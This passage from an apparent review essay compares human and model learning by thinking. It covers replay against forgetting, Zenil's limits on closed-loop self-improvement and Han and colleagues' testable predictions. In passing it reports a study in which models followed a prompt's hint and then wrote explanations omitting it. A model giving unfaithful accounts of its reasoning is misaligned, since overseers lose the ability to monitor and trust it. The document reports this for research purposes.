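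| Each round's text looks like the last | Track the learnable information gain, and retrain the small model when the task changes | The round contained too little text to measure the gain well |
| Reasoning gives worse answers than no reasoning | Ask the same questions both ways and score each type of question separately | Too few questions of one type |
| Accuracy sticks at the level that a simple rule would reach | See whether the remaining mistakes are all exceptions to the rule | Some of the exceptions are errors in the labels |
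| An agent searches for the answer it expects, or stops searching | Read its searches, and compare them with those it makes without reasoning | It already knows the answer |

Labelled questions are the most useful of these checks, because they provide the only outside evidence that the model's answers are getting worse. A developer who uses them to choose among many versions should keep a separate set of them for the final test.

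People can do something similar by writing down how confident they are and why. When they come back to the question, they can list what they have since learned from outside. If the list is empty but they are more confident, they should look for a step in their reasoning that someone else could check, such as multiplying 89 by 97. If there is no such step, they have probably counted the same evidence twice.

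## Deciding how far the human evidence applies to models

Thinking reportedly makes people worse at six tasks, but it clearly made models worse at only three of them, so a finding about people does not automatically hold for models. Whether a finding also holds for models depends on why the learner needs to think, what it already knows, how it keeps the results, and whether information theory limits models more than people.

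### Why a learner needs to think at all

A rough calculation supports Lombrozo's view that learners with limited resources should work out conclusions only as they need them. Someone who knows 1,000 facts could combine them in 499,500 pairs, and most of the conclusions would never be useful. Drawing them all in advance would also spread mistakes. If each fact independently has a 95% chance of being true, the facts behind a conclusion have a 90% chance of all being true when there are two of them, and an 81% chance when there are four.

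Lombrozo expects thinking to play a different role in machines without such limits, and in those that work in narrow fields with predictable questions. A system with very reliable storage might recall an answer that a person has to work out.

So far, developers have used more computing power to make models reason for longer, and models reason more on the problems that people find hard. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) reports that the length of a model's reasoning correlated with people's average response times on seven kinds of reasoning problem, with coefficients from 0.34 to 0.89. Some of this correlation could arise because longer questions take both people and models longer. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) controlled for question length in a test of finding the best explanation for a set of facts, and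 the correlation remained highly significant for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI.

*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) tested two of OpenAI's open models on six reasoning tasks at three effort settings that a user can request, and the models matched people about equally well at every setting. The setting capped how much a model could write but did not change how it divided its effort between easy and hard problems, which it had probably learned in training.

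The 2025 paper warns that these correlations do not show that people and models reason in the same way. A long multiplication takes more steps than a short one for any person or model that works in steps. But the correlations do suggest that models still face a limit like the human one. A network does a roughly fixed amount of computing for each token, so a harder problem takes more tokens, which take more time and money. In *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026), reasoning cut models' errors about motion and inertia to between a fifth and a third of the number they made without it. It also took so long that the researchers ran most of their tests without it.

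Lombrozo's prediction may still come true in another way. Someone who works out a conclusion stores it only in their own memory, while a developer can train it into a model that answers millions of people. Suppose reasoning out an answer takes 1,000 tokens each time, and storing it in the weights takes as much computing as 200,000 tokens. Storing it saves computing after the question has been asked about 200 times. Few people need to answer the same question that often, but a popular model might receive it 200 times in a day. Developers therefore have a stronger reason than people to turn in-context gains into lasting ones, though a stored mistake also reaches every user.

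### Knowledge the learner cannot state

A learner's thinking can only draw on what the learner already has. *Learning Ex Nihilo* (Bringsjord and Govindarajulu, 2019) describes a dinner guest, Robert, watching a waiter fill his glass from a bottle labelled "Louis Roederer". He doesn't recognise the name, but he sees bubbles, knows which countries make most sparkling wine, and can tell that the name is French, so he concludes that he has Champagne. Robert uses what he sees, what he already knows and his curiosity, although the paper calls this learning "from nothing".

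Robert could list his premises if asked, but people often can't. In 2020 the psychologist Fiery Cushman wrote about rationalisation, which means making up reasons for something one has already done. These reasons are often not the real cause, but Cushman argued that people can still learn from them because evolution, experience and culture have built reliable knowledge into instincts, habits and customs. The child with the shoes could learn about spiders this way. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu would not call this knowledge, because they require a justification that the learner can state.

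The developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith described the stages by which people gain access to their own skills. At first a child can do something without being able to say how. Later the child's other mental processes can work on the skill, then the child becomes aware of it, and finally can put it into words. The players who traced a push from gear to gear, and then noticed the alternation in their own tracing, seem to have gone through some of these stages. She suspected that only humans could gain such access, and judged that the neural networks of the 1980s and 1990s fell short of it.

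Models learn mostly from human text, and it is not obvious whether this leaves them more or less to learn by thinking than people have. It could leave less, because writers have already put into words what they noticed. For example, a model that explains why people check their shoes may only be repeating a page that mentions spiders. Text also omits much of what people know without words, such as how a rod feels when they twist it.

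On the other hand, text contains patterns that no writer stated. Han and colleagues give the example of word vectors, the lists of numbers that a network learns for each word by predicting text. Taking the vector for "king", subtracting the one for "man" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result close to "queen", though nobody taught the network that relation. Models are also trained on far more text than any person reads, so they hold many more pairs of facts that nobody has put together, like the railway and the snow. Models probably have more to extract than people do on subjects that people write about, and less on physical skills.

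The lessons models extract from their own habits are less trustworthy than those people extract from theirs. A custom of checking shoes before putting them on may survive partly because people who didn't check got bitten. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, whether or not it was true, so a model that explains its own habits may only recover a common opinion. Habits from reinforcement learning with an answer key are better grounded. For example, R1-Zero learned to stop and reconsider because doing so led to more correct answers.

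Models are also unreliable when they describe their own reasoning. Han and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which models often followed a prompt's hint about the answer, then wrote explanations that never mentioned the hint. In their review of self-improvement, Zhang and colleagues conclude that current models have only "quasi-introspection". The models can monitor themselves to some extent, but there is no evidence that they can form a complete description of how they work, which Zhang and colleagues consider necessary for a system to redesign itself fully.

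People cannot describe themselves completely either, and psychologists have known since the 1970s that they readily invent reasons for their judgements. Cushman argues that an inaccurate account of a habit can still be useful if the habit came from a reliable source. A developer choosing rationales for training should therefore care more about whether each step is correct than about whether the rationale describes how the model got its answer. Someone who wants to use the rationales to monitor the model needs them to be correct and to describe how it got its answer.

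### Keeping what thinking produced

The theory of complementary learning systems is one explanation of how people usually learn new things without losing old skills. The hippocampus, a region deep in the brain, stores new experiences quickly, while the outer layer of the brain learns slowly. The hippocampus replays recent experiences, often during sleep, so that the slower system can learn them alongside older ones. *Discovery by Dreaming* (2026) notes that replay in animals also recombines memories, and that the updated theory emphasises replay's role in finding general patterns. The brain may therefore do some of its thinking during sleep, as well as storing the results.

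A developer who fine-tunes a model changes the same weights that hold everything else it knows, so the new material can overwrite the old. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, showed it by training a small model on four tasks in turn, which were adding numbers, reversing their digits, sorting the digits, and adding numbers but keeping only the last three digits. With ordinary training, the model lost each task as it learned the next. The researchers then added a form of replay:

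1. Before each new task, they save a frozen copy of the model.
2. The copy writes examples of the earlier tasks.
3. The model trains on the new task and the copy's examples together.

With replay, the model kept all four skills. It trained on its own outputs with no outside signal about the old tasks. This worked because the aim was to keep what the model knew, though replay also preserves the model's mistakes. By the data-processing inequality, a closed loop can't add information about the world, but it can preserve the information the model already has.

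The method also worked on a Llama model with a billion weights, which the researchers taught to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Given only a start-of-text marker, the model wrote articles and code much like its pretraining data. Training it to keep its predictions on this text unchanged almost eliminated the drop in its scores on three tests of science and general knowledge. When the researchers instead trained it to predict text from a different model's pretraining data, it forgot more than it did without replay.

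Replay cannot make room in a model that is already full. According to Marek and colleagues, a network can store about two to four bits per weight, so one with six million weights holds at most three megabytes. After they pretrained a model of that size on 17,000 tokens per weight, it could get better at Spanish only by getting worse at English, whereas a model pretrained on 20 tokens per weight could improve its Spanish without losing its English. Developers sometimes train small models on as many as 60,000 tokens per weight to keep running costs low, and such models may have little room to store conclusions they reach themselves.

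Spare room does not guarantee that a model will keep learning well, though. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes a model that updated its weights on six tasks in sequence. Without replay, it absorbed more of the new material early on than it did with replay (46.2% against 40.8%), but less by the end (23.6% against 27.9%). Both versions ended up absorbing only about half as much as on the first task, although neither ran short of space. Each version was run only once, so the exact figures matter less than the decline.

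Most sleep-inspired methods aim only to prevent forgetting, and *Discovery by Dreaming* criticises earlier ones for ignoring recombination. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) proposes a sleep phase that combines memory consolidation with self-improvement, but its tests of sequential learning cover only consolidation. Training a model on the implications of a document, which it draws by connecting the text with what it already knows, gives better evidence that models can store new combinations. SEAL trains a model on its own notes in this way, but the model gradually forgot earlier passages, so replay would be a natural addition.

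A system can also keep its results outside the weights, much as a person keeps a notebook. Han and colleagues describe Voyager, an agent built on a language model that plays Minecraft. For each task, Voyager writes a program, tries it in the game, and, if it works, saves it in a library for later use. New programs do not overwrite old ones. Voyager collected 3.3 times as many different items as earlier agents. It learned partly from an outside signal, because the game tested every program.

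### Whether a closed loop can drive improvement

The most general objection to self-training applies no matter how well a model stores its results. In *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, Zenil (2026) originally argued that as the share of human data in its training shrinks towards zero, a model must degenerate, losing variety while its picture of the truth drifts at random. He also used the data-processing inequality to conclude that intelligence cannot grow in a closed loop.

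Zenil has since revised the paper and narrowed these claims. Suppose that in each round, human data removes a fraction of the model's remaining error equal to its share of the training text. If the share is 1/2 in the first round, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on, the error left after nine rounds is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 9/10 = 1/10

of the original. It keeps shrinking towards zero, although the share of human data does too. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the original error remains however long training continues. The total influence of the outside data therefore matters more than its share in the latest round.

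The revised paper rests more weight on a simpler argument. Suppose a new model R trains only to imitate the text of an old model Q. Its average penalty is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

where H(Q) is the unpredictability of the old model's text, which training cannot change, and D(Q‖R) measures how far the new model differs from the old. The penalty is lowest when D is zero, which means that the two models are identical. Perfect imitation therefore gives no improvement. Sharpening changes a model only because the developer keeps some of its answers and discards others.

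Zenil concludes that any improvement comes from whatever selects or corrects the text, so researchers should treat that as part of the learning system. A proof checker, for example, rejects an invalid proof however confident the model is. The rules of chess are also independent of the model, but that independence is lost when a model selects text by its own judgement. This fits the evidence that votes can make a model better or worse, depending on which answer it already favours.

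The inequality limits people as much as models, but it leaves both free to gain usable information by thinking, and Zenil's revised paper makes much the same point. Suppose a learner holds a list of eight digits, seven of them 0 and one of them 1, and has to say where the 1 is. The list settles the question, so it contains log₂ 8 = 3 bits about the answer. A learner with time to look at only four of the digits finds the 1 half the time and otherwise has four places left to choose from, so on average it gains

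3 − ½ × log₂ 4 = 2 bits

Looking at three more digits gives it the third bit, though the list has not changed. Zenil also withdrew the original paper's claim that his proposed alternative, a search for short computer programs that could have generated the data, offers a way to escape the inequality. The revision says that the search obeys the inequality and can only help a learner with limited computing power find a good explanation sooner, which is also the most that learning by thinking can offer.

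The objection is stronger against unlimited improvement. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, interprets Zenil's result as ruling out unlimited improvement unless the system gets a lasting supply of outside signals or a new kind of architecture, but allowing limited gains. It contrasts this with a position paper by Tom Schaul, who argued that an agent in a closed system can master any ability if its feedback is informative and matches the goal, its experience is broad enough, and it has enough capacity.

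Much of the disagreement is over the word "closed". Schaul's closed system can contain a source of good feedback, such as the rules of a game, but Zenil would count that feedback as coming from outside the model. Both agree that a chess program can improve by playing itself. In subjects such as history or medicine, both still face the problem that nothing inside the system reliably shows whether an answer is right. Zenil adds that a system meant to improve at everything would also have to improve its own evaluator, and would then need some way to tell whether the new evaluator was better. People get around this by gathering more evidence from the world, which extends what they can work out next.

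### Four differences and five predictions

Han and colleagues propose that the failures of self-training follow from four structural differences between people and models. They compare what each process achieves, not how a brain or a network carries it out. They interpret other people's results rather than reporting new experiments, and several of those results show a weaker contrast between people and models than their framework suggests.

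| Difference | People | Models | How sharp it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the thinking | A monitoring process partly separate from the one that produced the thought | The same weights that produced it | Moderate, since people rarely see flaws in arguments they know are their own |
| Contact with the world | Perception and other people keep correcting them | A loop can run on the model's outputs alone | Very sharp in a closed loop, much less so when a developer adds an outside check |
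| What simulation uses | Memories of seeing and moving | Words and symbols | Sharp for pulleys, less so for systems such as Dreamer 4 that learn from video |
| Cost | Limited time favours shortcuts | Trying 40 answers costs about 40 times as much as trying one | Slight, since both spend longer on harder problems |

Learning by thinking can be reliable without signals from outside the thinker, although Han and colleagues conclude that people and machines both need them. Llama judged TruthfulQA answers nearly as well after training on labels it had chosen for consistency as after training on the true labels. Similarly, someone who factorises 8,633 can check the result by multiplying the factors. Outside signals matter most when the learner has no easy way to check an answer and when training continues for many rounds.

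The framework is more useful for its predictions, which Han and colleagues want researchers to test with the model and the amount of computing held constant:

1. Self-correction helps more when the model can use an outside check, such as running its code, than when it only criticises itself.
2. Without an outside check, the benefit depends on how well the model's criticism separates its right answers from its wrong ones.
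3. Reasoning helps more on tasks that need more steps, provided something can check the steps.
4. A model that trains repeatedly on its own outputs produces less varied text, and adding a fixed share of outside data slows the loss.
5. Models do worse on problems about physical or spatial situations than on the same problems in abstract symbols, and extra attempts help more with the symbolic versions.

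Existing results support the first two predictions. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics fell when it reviewed its answers without feedback, and the second prediction closely resembles the generation-verification gap. The third is harder to judge because a task with more steps also gives an unnoticed mistake more chances to spread.

For the fourth prediction, Han and colleagues suggest measuring variety partly by the share of word sequences in the text that are distinct. In the 15-round run by Wang and colleagues, the model lost many of its ways of solving problems, but that measure did not detect the loss. A test based only on wording could therefore wrongly reject the prediction, so counting different solutions would be a better test.

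The fifth prediction has had the least testing, and it bears most directly on whether the evidence about human simulation applies to models. A researcher could test it with two problems that have the same logic, asking a model which way the last of several gears turns, and then what the last letter is in a row where each letter must be the opposite of its neighbour. If the model solved 90% of the letter problems and 70% of the gear problems, and many more attempts did not narrow the difference, the gears themselves would be the difficulty. In the mechanics study, reasoning improved performance, which suggests that reasoning in words can help a good deal with physical problems, but the study had no symbolic versions for comparison.
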